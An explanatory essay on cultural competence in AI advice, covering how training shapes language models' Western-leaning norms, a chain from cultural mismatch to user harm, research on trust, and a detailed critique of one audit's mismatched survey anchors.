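# Cultural competence failures in AI advice and the risk of misplaced trust

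## What cultural competence means for a human or an AI adviser

Cultural competence is the ability to understand people whose norms and beliefs differ from one's own, respond to them suitably, and adjust as the conversation goes on. The idea took hold in the 1980s in American health and social services, where professionals often worked with families unlike their own. Researchers now apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people ask chatbots questions about parents, marriages, managers and distress that they might otherwise ask a relative or a counsellor.

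Suppose a woman of 24 writes that she has won a place on a film course but her parents want her to stay in accountancy, and she asks what to do. One good adviser tells her that she is the one who will live with the career, helps her work out whether she can afford the course, and drafts a calm message telling her parents her decision. Another good adviser starts by trying to understand whether the parents are worried about her income, her marriage prospects, or what the relatives will say. The adviser then looks for an aunt who could speak on her behalf and a plan the family could accept, perhaps deferring her place and earning a salary for one more year.

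An adviser can't call either answer wrong without knowing who is asking. If she supports herself and has already argued the point for two years, the family plan takes another year and gains her little. If her salary pays her brother's school fees, the calm message could lose her much more than a job. Either woman could live in Mumbai or Manchester, so an adviser can't tell from her city which answer fits.

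A cultural mismatch is a gap between the norms an answer assumes and those of the person who asked, or of the people that person must deal with. The norms of those other people are easy to forget. For example, a woman may believe that her career is nobody else's business but still have to discuss it with parents who disagree.

### From competence to humility

The standard definition of cultural competence comes from *Towards a Culturally Competent System of Care* (Cross, Bazron and colleagues, 1989), a monograph on services for minority children with severe emotional disturbances. It defines cultural competence as "a set of congruent behaviors, attitudes, and policies" that lets an agency and its staff work effectively across cultures. The monograph ranks agencies on a six-point scale. The lowest point is cultural destructiveness, for which it cites the boarding schools that tried to erase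 Native American culture. The midpoint, cultural blindness, most closely matches what critics find in AI advice. Staff at a culturally blind agency believe that the dominant group's ways of helping work for everyone. They mean well and treat all clients alike, but the service is nearly useless to all but the most assimilated. Even a phrase like "family involvement" is misunderstood if the agency means parents and children while the client means grandparents and cousins too.

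Training courses turned cultural competence into facts about groups, which are easier to teach. *Cultural Humility Versus Cultural Competence* (Tervalon and Murray-García, 1998) describes a case in which such training made a nurse worse at reading her patient. A Latina patient was moaning a few hours after surgery, and a Latino physician remarked that she seemed to be in a great deal of pain. The nurse dismissed his remark because she had taken a course in cross-cultural medicine and "knew" that Hispanic patients overexpress their pain.

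Tervalon and Murray-García objected to defining competence as mastery of a "finite body of knowledge" and proposed cultural humility instead. At its core, humility means asking before assuming, and treating the other person as the authority on what their culture means to them. Their full version also commits physicians to lifelong self-criticism, to correcting the imbalance of power between doctor and patient, and to partnership with communities. For the practical part of their argument, they borrow the example of a patient who is Mexican American, a husband, a father, a Catholic, a mechanic, a night-school student and a resident of East Los Angeles. No course covers that combination, and only he can explain which parts of it are relevant to his illness.

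They did not reject cultural knowledge. A doctor who has never heard of coining, a Southeast Asian healing practice that leaves lines on the skin, may mistake a Cambodian child for a victim of abuse. Cross and colleagues had already warned that nobody becomes competent by reading a book or attending a workshop, so the criticism applies more to the courses than to the original definition. The two ideas have since converged, and the European Psychiatric Association's *EPA guidance on cultural competence training* treats humility as an integral part of such training. But *When in Rome…*, a study of health care for older South Asians in Ontario, cites several scholars who find that humility lacks a concrete definition. Without one, an evaluator can count the questions an adviser asks but has no obvious way to score the adviser's humility.

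### Duty, choice and what goes unsaid

Research in this field often uses the terms individualism and collectivism, which describe how far people expect a decision to depend on personal choice or on duty to family and group. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede made the contrast a standard way to compare countries, and much of the work on AI follows his approach. The calm message to the parents is individualist advice, while the search for a plan the family could accept is collectivist.

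The other pair, from the anthropologist Edward T. Hall, concerns how people convey meaning. In low-context communication they state it outright, while in high-context communication they rely on hints and shared understanding. When a father remarks over dinner that his friend's daughter has just made partner at her firm, he may be refusing permission for the film course. "Tell them plainly how you feel" is sound advice in a low-context family, but following it in his may come across as an attack.

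Both pairs describe populations, and national averages do not describe individuals. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) quantifies this using 10,000 answers that people in twelve countries gave to six questions in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. Guessing the most common answer to each question, ignoring nationality, is right 52.6% of the time. Guessing the most common answer in each respondent's own country is right 63.2% of the time. Using nationality therefore improves accuracy by 10.6 percentage points, but the guess is still wrong for more than one person in three.

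### How a language model comes by its norms

A model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text that is mostly English and mostly Western in outlook. Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*, observe that this text contains far more about Christmas than about Diwali. Developers then tune the model, first on example answers and then on ratings, where people or other models mark which of two replies is better and training makes the preferred kind more likely. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these ratings reflect the raters' cultural backgrounds. If raters prefer advice that respects the asker's autonomy, the model will produce more of it, even though nobody wrote that down as a rule.

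Recent studies suggest that tuning matters at least as much as the pretraining text. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) labelled 5.6 million samples from public datasets. It found cultural content in 65% of the web text used for pretraining, in 12% to 18% of two widely used tuning sets, and in under 1% of a set used to teach reasoning. It labelled only the prompts in the tuning data, so those figures measure the opportunity to learn about culture, and commercial developers' private data may differ. Ziaei had one open model, Llama 3.1 70B, simulate survey respondents before tuning and after each stage of it. Before tuning, the model's answers varied 1.22 times as much as those of real people. After the first stage they varied 0.59 times as much, as the model moved towards one typical answer per group. Later stages did not restore the spread.

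In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer a possible mechanism. They tuned small models on controlled mixtures of two groups' opinions, and the models' answers were more lopsided than the mixtures. Letting the models reason before answering removed most of this exaggeration, but they still leaned toward one group. The groups were Americans divided by party, education and religion, so extending the result to differences between countries is an inference.

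The effect of a model's country of origin is less clear. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, found that every model they could place leaned Western, including the Chinese ones. But Plum and colleagues cite a comparison of Chinese and American models in which each showed some of the values of its home culture. Both findings can be true if the home culture's influence is small compared with what the models share.

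### Knowing, framing and adapting

Tests of "cultural competence" in AI often measure quite different things. *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation* (Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues, 2026) tries to clarify the term. It adapts three established models of human intercultural skill, leaving out motives and feelings and keeping only what can show up in text. The result has three levels. Cultural awareness concerns whether the model has the relevant knowledge, and cultural sensitivity concerns how it frames that knowledge. Cultural competence, in this narrower sense, concerns whether it can adapt as the interaction develops.

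For the would-be film student, awareness means accurately describing how much say parents have over careers in families like hers. Sensitivity means doing so without treating the practice as backward or assuming it holds for every such family. Nejadgholi and colleagues give the example of the statement that Japanese workplaces value formality, which is accurate but becomes a stereotype when an adviser applies it to every region, generation and firm. Competence means changing the advice when she adds, two messages later, that her father has lost his job, and correcting the earlier answer if it assumed too much.

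A quiz on festivals and table manners therefore tests only awareness. *Culture is Everywhere*, by Oh, Cha and colleagues, criticizes a "trivia-centered paradigm" in AI testing. Tervalon and Murray-García raised much the same objection to courses for doctors. Nejadgholi and colleagues acknowledge a limit to their own scheme, which draws on models of human cultural competence developed around expatriates, managers and students abroad, who were trying to understand someone else's culture. Many users of AI want help with their own. The woman already knows her parents' norms far better than any model does, and she needs an adviser that will find out what those norms are.

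Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025) argue in *Meta-Cultural Competence* that cultures form a long tail. Religion, region, age and trade combine in so many ways that almost everyone belongs to some group that hardly appears in training data, and norms keep changing. They conclude that adding more facts will never close this gap, and that a system should instead detect when it is in an unfamiliar cultural situation, explain what the other person may not know, and ask for clarification. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (2026) likewise treats detecting a culturally sensitive exchange as a separate capability from answering well.

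This seems right but incomplete, because an adviser also needs knowledge to ask the right questions. An adviser who doesn't know that a career can be a family matter will not think to ask who else depends on the salary.

### Three ways to get it wrong

Suppose the woman mentions that she lives in Lagos. A model may still tell her that it is her life and that she should set boundaries with her parents. Giving her the same advice it would give anyone is cultural blindness, and it applies a foreign norm to her situation. Models are likely to make this mistake because they default to Western norms. *DiSCo* (2026) gave six models a choice among options from twelve cultures, with no information about the user. The models picked the British or American option about 35% of the time, compared with 17% if their choices had been evenly split.

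Or the model may tell her to give up the course because Nigerians honour their parents. It would then be applying a stereotype of her group, as the nurse did. Telling the model where the user lives is the obvious way to stop it from applying a foreign norm, but this also makes it easier for the model to stereotype the user.

Failing to ask is a separate fault, because an answer can fit by luck. A model that recommends the family plan to a woman whose family happens to want one has done no harm, but it would have told her neighbour the same thing even if the neighbour's family did not. Questions can also be unwelcome, since somebody who wants a two-line email does not want an interview first. It makes sense to count not asking as a failure only where the missing fact would have changed the advice.

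### The yardsticks: survey scores and effect sizes

Researchers need a record of local norms to judge whether advice departs from them, and they usually use the World Values Survey. The European University Institute's data guide, *World Values Survey*, lists seven waves of national sample surveys since 1981, in over 90 countries, with a common questionnaire on subjects such as religion, democracy and gender equality. An eighth wave began in January 2024, with fieldwork planned into 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *World Values Survey* page. *Tracking the Pulse of the People*, an account of the South African survey, reports that the core questionnaire has more than 200 questions.

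Some researchers use the data to place models on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which sorts countries along one axis from survival to self-expression values and another from traditional to secular-rational values. Nguyen and Ahmad did this with ten questions and found that changing only the prompt's tone could move a model by 2.4 map units, roughly the distance between some countries. The evidence that models lean Western is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any model's exact position.

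Others compare advice with a country's average answer. In an audit, a test that sends a model a fixed set of questions and scores the answers against a standard, Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, put ten dilemmas to three models, starting with a conflict between career and parents. To compare the two, the study converts each survey average to a scale from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist):

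score = 1 + 4 × (average − lowest possible answer) / (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

An average of 3 on a survey question with answers from 1 to 4 becomes 3.67 on a scale from 1 to 5. If the model's advice scores 4.67, the gap is one point. The researcher has to decide which survey question to match with each dilemma, and a person's opinion about authority in general is not the same as the advice they would give their own daughter.

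Three statistics describe the size of a difference or relationship. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Jeripity Venkata found a d of 0.017 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a negligible difference, and 0.32 between Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.32 means that a randomly chosen Claude answer is more individualist than a randomly chosen Gemini answer about 59% of the time. With a d of 0.8, it would be 71%.

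A correlation, written r, shows how closely two measures rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship, and its square gives the share of variation the measures have in common. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, the two AI judges' scores for the advice correlated at 0.575, so they shared about a third of their variation. Two judges' scores can differ even when r is 1, for example if one judge marks every answer a full point higher than the other. A correlation also does not show that one thing causes another.

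An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups, where the odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If 20% of one group drop out of treatment and 10% of another, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and the odds ratio is 2.25, close to the ratio of the percentages, which is 2. The difference between these ratios is larger when the event is common. If 80% of one group drop out and 60% of the other, the odds ratio is 2.67, although dropout is only a third more common in the first group.

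## The argument that misplaced trust leads to harm, and the objections to it

Five things have to happen in turn for a model's advice to harm a user through a cultural mismatch. First, the advice conflicts with local norms. Second, the user believes that the model understands her culture, a belief known as perceived attunement. Third, she fails to notice the conflict. Fourth, she acts on the advice. Fifth, acting on it harms her where she lives, for example through a breach with her family, loss of face, physical danger or an abandoned treatment.

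The figures below are invented. They start with 1,000 people who ask a chatbot about a family dispute, and each percentage applies only to the people left in the row above.

| Step | Invented chance | People left |
|---|---|---|
| The answer assumes a norm that does not fit | 60% | 600 |
| The user believes the adviser understands their culture | 50% | 300 |
| The user does not notice the mismatch | 80% | 240 |
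| The user acts on the advice | 10% | 24 |
| The act has a local cost | 25% | 6 |

Six people in 1,000 come to harm, although the model gets the norm wrong for most of the 1,000. The total cannot exceed the smallest percentage in the chain. If only 10% of people act on the advice, at most 100 in 1,000 can be harmed by it, even if every other step goes wrong for everyone. An error of a given number of percentage points also changes the total most when it is in the smallest figure. Raising the chance of a mismatch from 60% to 65% brings the total to 6.5 people, while raising the chance of acting from 10% to 15% brings it to nine. To estimate the total harm, it is therefore more useful to find out how many people act on such advice before measuring the mismatch more precisely.

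Researchers can't simply multiply percentages from separate studies, because each step depends on the ones before it. People who feel understood are probably less watchful and readier to act, so using averages for the general public could make the total too low. The chain also doesn't measure severity: one of the six may have had an awkward dinner, and another may have lost her home. It leaves out benefits too, and some of the 18 people who acted without local harm may be better off for it.

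### Barkin's case from Indonesia

Much of the worry is that users who feel understood will not notice when advice doesn't fit their culture. Barkin (2026), in *AI fluency hides a persistent Western bias*, an essay for The Conversation that Asia Times also ran, argues that fluent language makes this likely. Barkin, an anthropologist who has studied Indonesia for more than 30 years, describes a friend there who asked ChatGPT, in Indonesian, how to handle a family dispute. The reply had flawless grammar and a suitable tone, but it advised him to put his own preferences first, communicate directly and consider cutting off relatives who did not respect his boundaries. The friend felt that something was wrong. Barkin traces the problem to American assumptions about individual autonomy, which fit poorly with the Indonesian emphasis on consensus and family harmony.

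Barkin then questioned ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English and Indonesian about education, responsibility, well-being and several Indonesian terms that are hard to translate. When he asked about *pendidikan*, the Indonesian word for education, the answers focused on individual development, autonomy, critical thinking and preparation for work. They largely left out ethical discipline, which Indonesian traditions of schooling have long emphasized.

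His questions about *malu* produced a starker result. Translators often use "shame", but anthropologists describe something closer to an awareness of one's place among other people. Someone may feel malu after speaking out of turn in front of elders, or when a relative's behaviour reflects badly on the household. When Barkin asked the models to define the word, they mentioned this social side. When he used it in a scenario without asking for a definition, all three treated it as a private feeling. One reply called it a normal emotional reaction and recommended self-reflection and building confidence. But a man who feels malu because he contradicted his uncle in public may need to visit the uncle and put things right rather than build his confidence.

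All three models would have done well on a test of definitions. Plum and colleagues describe the same gap in earlier research, in which models recognized that countries differ in their values but often failed to adjust their advice to match.

Barkin uses research on film audiences to explain why users might miss the problem. The anthropologist Brian Larkin found that Muslim viewers in Kano, in northern Nigeria, interpreted Bollywood films by Islamic moral standards and took them to support local ideas of propriety. Barkin argues that audiences can do this only if they know that a film comes from somewhere else. A chatbot's advice has no visible origin. It reaches people in their own language, in a conversation that feels attentive, so a foreign assumption can pass as "a shared premise within a dialogue".

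Barkin adds that models do their core reasoning in English and translate at the end. The evidence on this is mixed. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (Bafna, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that models first solve a task largely independently of the target language and then translate the answer, although that does not make the first stage American. For *Do AIs think differently in different languages?* (2025), the journalist Kelsey Piper put 15 questions to three models in six languages, three times each. Piper found the answers strikingly similar across languages, and noticed Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoning in English before it replied in another language. By contrast, *Multilingualism is a blind spot in AI systems*, from the Dutch research institute CWI, describes models that gave more economically progressive answers in Dutch and more centre-conservative ones in English. The language of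 the prompt mattered more than the nationality researchers assigned to the model.

Even where answers differ between languages, culture may not be the reason. ChatGPT put good manners first when asked in Chinese which qualities children should learn. This looks like a Chinese influence, but DeepSeek, a Chinese model, consistently chose tolerance and respect when Piper asked it the same question in Chinese. She concluded that people should be slow to offer cultural explanations when the cause is often random variation.

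Her warning also applies to Barkin's evidence, which is small and rests on interpretation. Neither his essay nor the University of Puget Sound's account of his journal article, *Epistemological Persistence in Multilingual AI*, reports the number of prompts or how often each result recurred. He compares the answers with scholars' accounts of Indonesian concepts, but many Indonesian parents today may also see education as a route to a job. The university warns that such advice could alienate users from their communities, but neither source describes anyone who was harmed by following it. Barkin's friend noticed the mismatch, so that story doesn't show misplaced trust leading to harm.

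### When trust is justified

Users can't check every answer, so they need some idea of when to trust an adviser. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) argue that trust in an assistant is justified only if it can do what it is supposed to do (competence) and fits the user's values and interests (alignment). Its developers also need the skill and the motivation to build such an assistant. A skilled company might still build a travel assistant that favours hotels that have paid the company.

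Some philosophers call trust in a machine a category error because a machine has no commitments to betray. Manzini and colleagues reply that people still experience exchanges with AI as relationships of trust, and that complex, opaque systems leave people with the kind of uncertainty that trust involves.

People can easily infer from a system's fluent Indonesian that its advice reflects their idea of a good outcome, though fluency is very weak evidence of that. Manzini and colleagues cite research suggesting that human-like behaviour makes assistants seem friendly and familiar, which encourages users to see them as sharing their values. This can happen even when users know they are talking to a machine. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) draws on a related idea from economics, the credence good, whose quality the buyer can't observe directly. People judge such advice by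 its fluent language, confident tone and professional design, and a chatbot can supply all of these whether or not its advice fits the user's family.

People can like advice without acting on it. Bertina and Shakeri describe a study in which people compared ChatGPT's answers to 50 dilemmas with those of the newspaper columnists who had originally replied. The participants rated ChatGPT's answers as more empathetic and more helpful, but said they would still rather take their own problems to a human.

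Too little trust is also harmful. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that both low and high trust led laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses to follow or reject AI recommendations inappropriately. Those tasks have correct answers, which family disputes rarely do, so the result may not carry over exactly. But a blanket warning against AI advice about families could deter a user who has nobody else to ask. Manzini and colleagues expect distrust to be most common among groups such as older people and communities that technology has already disadvantaged.

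### Who is least likely to notice

An adult who has watched relatives fall out and make up can compare a chatbot's advice with that experience. A 15-year-old girl has much less experience to draw on, and may not realize how long a family rift can last. The Jakarta Post (2026) reported on a survey of 400 Indonesians from Generation Z (now aged about 14 to 29), in which 60% had confided personal issues to chatbots. The surveyors thought this was partly because they wanted to talk without fear of judgement. But if a teenager avoids her relatives' judgement by not confiding in them, they also lose the chance to spot bad advice.

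Migrants may remember the norms of their old country as they were years ago while still learning those of the new one. Models can make this adjustment harder. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, gave six models scenarios in which a person's preference conflicted with a local custom. In one, a guest in India wanted to eat while the food was hot, although custom was to wait for the host. On average, the models insisted on the custom most often when both people came from the same country and gave foreigners more leeway. A host might be less forgiving of a woman who has married into the family than of a tourist, and advice that treats her as a visitor could do her considerable harm.

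People who ask about someone else's culture have the least knowledge to check the advice against. Borah and colleagues also asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do in such scenarios and what would be socially appropriate. Participants agreed with one another least when judging scenarios from their own country. This fits older psychological research in which people saw more variety within their own group and understood unfamiliar groups through simpler schemas. A British manager who asks how to correct a Japanese colleague may find a simple rule about saving face entirely convincing.

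The person asking can also introduce the error. *The Culture Within* (2026) tested three models with prompts that contradicted the real norms in 75 countries. For every country, the models' answers matched the real norm less often than when the prompt gave only the country's name. The false norms changed the answers most for the countries on which the models had the least knowledge. A man with the wrong idea about his fiancée's family may therefore get advice that builds on his mistake.

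### Reinterpreting foreign advice

Many users, though, ask about their own families, and they have spent years adapting ideas from films, self-help books and cousins abroad. A woman in Jakarta who reads that she should set boundaries with her mother may turn this individualist advice into something her family can accept, such as skipping Sunday lunch once a month.

Barkin's reply, that people need to know where a message comes from before they can reinterpret it, is only partly convincing. His friend spotted the mismatch from the advice itself, but a suggestion to cut off one's relatives is hard to miss. Omissions are much harder to catch. Suppose someone asks how to care for her ageing father, and the chatbot considers only her savings and her career. Nothing in the answer sounds foreign, and she may not notice that it never mentioned her brothers. Experimenters can test this directly by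 giving people a culturally mismatched email and seeing whether they correct it before sending it.

Some users may also want an outsider's view. A young man who takes a problem to a chatbot because his relatives would judge him already knows the local norm, and he may want advice that departs from it.

### When the local norm is bad advice

A local norm can be a poor guide even for people who share it. If most people in a town think wives should not take jobs, or that families should hide a son's schizophrenia, advice that departs from the majority view may be better for the person asking. One of Piper's questions came from a woman whose husband had hit her during an argument. In every language, the models told her it was not her fault, asked whether she was safe and recommended support organizations. Piper rejects cultural relativism and does not want developers to train a sexist AI to suit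 people with sexist views.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue generally against copying majority values. They cite UNICEF's estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month and that roughly 30% of adults believe physical punishment is necessary. They write that a model that faithfully reproduced every group's typical view "gives bias a menu." Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. For example, about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt say it is common to get a job through *wasta*, or personal connections. Kazeev and Phan treat this finding as a preference, but people can resent a practice they know is common.

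The objection does mean that not every mismatch can be counted as a harm. In Jeripity Venkata's ten-country audit, for example, a gap between a model's advice and the national average could be a mistake or an improvement.

But an adviser who rejects a norm still has to take it into account, because even someone who is right to reject it can do harm by leaving out the consequences of breaking it. A woman may be right to accept a job against her in-laws' wishes and still need to plan for what they will do when they find out. Similarly, an employee with depression can safely tell his manager in one office but lose his career by doing so in another. He needs treatment either way, but in the second office he may need to get it in confidence.

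### Follow the norm, challenge it or lay out the options

In a community where families keep depression quiet, a man who is open with his doctor about his own might ask for advice on whether to tell his fiancée's parents. An adviser who follows the norm would tell him to say nothing. One who challenges it would tell him that illness is no disgrace and that he should be open. A third would explain what he might lose either way and suggest that he talk to his fiancée first.

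Several researchers favour adapting to the user's culture. *Whispers of Many Shores* (2025) describes a system of several AI agents that aims to fit its replies to that culture. Plum and colleagues argue that some "bias" is desirable because it lets a model take a particular culture's point of view. Adapting respects people who do not want a foreign company's values in their homes, but it does not settle whose norm the model should follow when the man, his fiancée and her parents disagree. *PLURAL* (2026), a global dataset of values, expressly leaves the handling of conflicting or controversial values to others. A model can also be more traditional than anyone involved. In the scenarios from Borah and colleagues, a small Mistral model kept choosing the custom even when both people preferred to drop it.

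Kazeev and Phan want models to challenge some norms and adapt to others. They say models should adapt their language, formality and assumptions about diet to the user, and should also adapt on legitimate trade-offs, such as individualism against collectivism or direct against indirect communication. They call career advice that imposes individualist assumptions on collectivist users "incompetent, not principled". But they also want a minimum standard that no local majority can override, which requires a model to pursue competence within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Critics may say that this standard is itself Western. Kazeev and Phan concede that any defence of it comes from some tradition, but reply that each part can be checked against something other than popular opinion. For instance, a false claim can be identified by checking the facts, and a bad plan by looking at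 its outcomes.

This works well for physical punishment, where research on the harm to children provides an outside benchmark, but less well for a wife's right to take a job. Kazeev and Phan say gender roles have no such benchmark, and by their own rule, a value without one counts as a legitimate trade-off as long as the advice stays accurate, competent, honest and lawful. A household rule against wives working could pass that test in many countries. To exclude it, they would need a further principle, such as equality or the woman's own consent, and would have to defend it against the same charge of being Western.

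*NORMCRAFT* (2026) recommends presenting norms as expectations that apply only in some situations, and letting users explain their circumstances, dispute a norm or decline advice based on it. It also recommends that respect for individual agency and protection from harm guide the reply when custom conflicts with a user's expressed needs. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) supports this flexibility by arguing that there is no single moral canon that a globally deployed AI should align with.

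Offering a list of options reflects cultural assumptions. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) argues that model advice is less prescriptive than any specific community would consider adequate. Someone who expects an elder to tell him what to do may take a balanced list as a refusal to help. A balanced list is also the wrong response in an emergency, such as when a woman whose husband has hit her needs to know how to get to safety. And a model can't list the local drawbacks of each option unless it has learned them, which is least likely for the communities that appear least in its training data.

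At present, a single detail in the prompt can change a model's position. In small samples examined for *The Culture Within*, all three models described norms about gender roles as outdated stereotypes when the prompt named no country, but accepted the same norms when the country was added. A woman may therefore be told that a rule is sexist if she doesn't mention where she lives, and that she should work around it if she does.

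## Audits that compare models' advice with local norms

The first of the five steps to harm is the easiest to study because an auditor can check whether a model's advice conflicts with local norms without involving human users. The hard part is choosing a standard for what people in each country think is right, and a bad standard can produce precise figures that mean very little.

### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

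Jeripity Venkata's April 2026 audit uses ten dilemmas on which cultures differ. In one, a woman married six months ago, and her husband and both families expect her to give up her career. In another, relatives are already planning the asker's wedding to someone the asker feels nothing for. A third asker has severe anxiety and a family who say that seeing a therapist would shame them. Every prompt ends with "What should I do?"

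Jeripity Venkata put these dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of imaginary users in ten countries. The prompts came in four versions: in English with no country, in the local language with no country, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. The first version served only as an American baseline, and each of the other nine countries got the remaining three. That makes 28 prompts for each dilemma and 840 answers from the three models.

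Two other AI models acted as judges. They rated each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), with 3 as balanced. Jeripity Venkata averaged the two ratings and subtracted an anchor, the country's average answer to a related question in the World Values Survey, converted to the same scale:

misalignment = advice score − survey anchor

A positive result means the advice is more individualist than expected from the survey. In the audit's example, India's anchor for women's careers is 2.08, so an answer scoring 3.9 has a misalignment of 3.9 − 2.08 = +1.82.

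The average gap across all 840 answers was +0.76. GPT-5.4 (+0.92) and Claude (+0.89) had larger average gaps than Gemini (+0.46). Nigeria had the widest gap of any country, at +1.85, and Japan had the only negative one, at −0.43. The largest gaps by topic were for women's careers (+1.85) and arranged marriage (+1.78). The exception was work, where the models were slightly more deferential than the anchors (−0.26) when users asked whether to tell a manager that his decision was wrong.

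### Four anchors from the wrong questions

These gaps depend on the anchors, and four of the five survey questions behind them are the wrong ones. The audit gives a number and a label for each question, but only the question about religion has a number that matches its label in the World Values Survey's list of variables.

| Audit's label | Number | What the survey asked about | Dilemmas scored against it |
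|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Q71 | Confidence in the government | Career against parents' wishes, manager, doctor |
| Gender roles | Q75 | Confidence in universities | Wife's career |
| Divorce | Q45 | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad | Arranged marriage, unhappy marriage |
| Obedience | Q31 | Whether men make better business executives than women | Eldest child moving abroad, reporting a relative |
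| Religion | Q6 | Importance of religion in life | Therapy, religious event |

The audit's anchors for "obedience" seem to come from the wrong data rather than from typing errors. They are 5.00 for Germany, 4.65 for the United States and 3.08 for China. The World Values Survey's published counts for the executives question give averages of 3.37, 3.24 and 2.68 for the same countries, on a scale from 1 to 4. A single linear formula converts these three averages into the audit's three anchors.

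Other anchors don't fit their labels. The "divorce" figures would make Indians more accepting of divorce than Germans or Americans. On "gender roles", Germany (2.09) comes out more traditional than Nigeria (2.40), probably because three-quarters of Germans said in the World Values Survey that they had at least quite a lot of confidence in universities. Mexico gets a fully individualist 5.00 for "authority", and 54% of Mexicans in the survey had no confidence at all in their government, but people who distrust their government may still expect their children to obey them.

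The audit also converts survey answers into anchors incorrectly. By its formula, a country can reach 5.00 only if every respondent gives the most extreme answer. In the World Values Survey, 80.6% of Japanese respondents called greater respect for authority a bad thing, which should give an anchor of about 4.6, and 90.6% of Nigerian respondents called it a good thing, which should give about 1.2. The audit gives Japan 5.00 and Nigeria 1.00. It seems to have assigned 1.00 to the lowest-scoring country in the data and 5.00 to the highest, which exaggerates the differences between countries.

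The worked example also uses 2.08 as India's anchor for women's careers, but the audit's full table lists that anchor as 1.00, and 2.08 is India's average over all five questions. Using 1.00 would raise the misalignment to +2.90, though neither 1.00 nor 2.08 measures what Indians think about wives who work.

The audit's tables also make it possible to separate the advice from the anchors, as the averages below show.

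| Country | Average advice | Average anchor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.9 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.2 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.2 |
| Brazil | 4.13 | 3.24 | +0.9 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.8 |
| Germany | 4.22 | 3.51 | +0.7 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.6 |
| South Korea | 3.87 | 3.34 | +0.5 |
| Mexico | 3.69 | 3.52 | +0.2 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.4 |

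Advice for every country except India falls between 3.65 and 4.23, while the anchors range from 2.05 to 4.11, so the ranking of countries by gap depends mostly on the anchors. The audit's text lists Nigeria and India as the countries with the largest gaps, but India's gap is the fifth largest, and India is the one country whose users got nearly balanced advice.

The simpler finding that judges rated the models' advice as leaning towards the individual still holds. The advice leaned furthest on women's careers and arranged marriage, where the average score was above 4. The workplace exception also partly holds. The dilemmas about a manager, a doctor and parents who object to a career share the same anchor, so any difference between them comes from the advice alone. The models advised more caution towards a manager, but that prompt includes a warning that open objections could seriously damage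 the asker's career, so caution may simply be good advice.

Jeripity Venkata also checked that the average gap remained when a statistical model allowed for similarities among answers to the same dilemma or for the same country. This check does not test whether the anchors are valid. The author has published all the answers and scores, so anyone could recalculate the gaps with better survey questions.

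### Japan's reversal

Japan's gap is negative because its anchor is the highest of the ten, not because the models single Japan out. Their advice for Japan averages 3.68, almost identical to the averages for Mexico and China. Jeripity Venkata instead attributes the Japanese result to a stereotype, arguing that English-language text preserves an old picture of a hierarchical, group-minded Japan and that the models advise Japanese users accordingly.

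For four of the ten dilemmas, that anchor is 5.00, the top of the scale, so no advice could count as too individualist. Two of those dilemmas concern marriage, and their anchor comes from the question about respect for authority. The other two, about therapy and a religious event, use the importance of religion. That may not capture attitudes to therapy, since a Japanese man can care nothing for religion and still hide his depression from the neighbours.

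As a test, Jeripity Venkata removed the three dilemmas about marriage and women's careers, and Japan's gap widened to −0.48. The test kept the two religion anchors of 5.00. A separate weakness in the claim that the models' picture is out of date is that the Japanese average on respect for authority was already 2.73 out of 3 in the World Values Survey's 2010 round, compared with 2.79 in 2019.

A poor anchor is therefore enough to explain the reversal, though the models may also stereotype Japan. Adding "I am from Japan" to a prompt in Japanese lowered the average score from 3.90 to 3.63. The equivalent sentence lowered Mexico's score from 4.05 to 3.52 and China's from 3.95 to 3.50, so the drop is not unique to Japan. Researchers would have to show Japanese readers both versions of the advice to find out whether the shift is a stereotype or a sensible adjustment.

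### Language, country and the AI judges

The audit also compared prompts that named the same country but were written in different languages. Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice was 0.09 points more individualist, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study may have been too small to detect a shift of that size, which was about two-thirds of Gemini's, so the result does not justify Jeripity Venkata's conclusion that GPT-5.4 responds only to the stated country. The evidence that language affected the other two models is also fairly weak after accounting for the author's three tests.

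The language effects are small, little more than twice the difference between two sets of answers to identical prompts. Nigeria's "local language" is English, so its prompts without a country are the same as the American baseline, but the Nigerian answers scored 4.17 and the American ones 4.23. That difference can only come from chance variation in the models' output or from the judges, who knew which country each user supposedly came from. Naming the country had a larger effect, with "I am from Nigeria" lowering the score from 4.17 to about 3.8.

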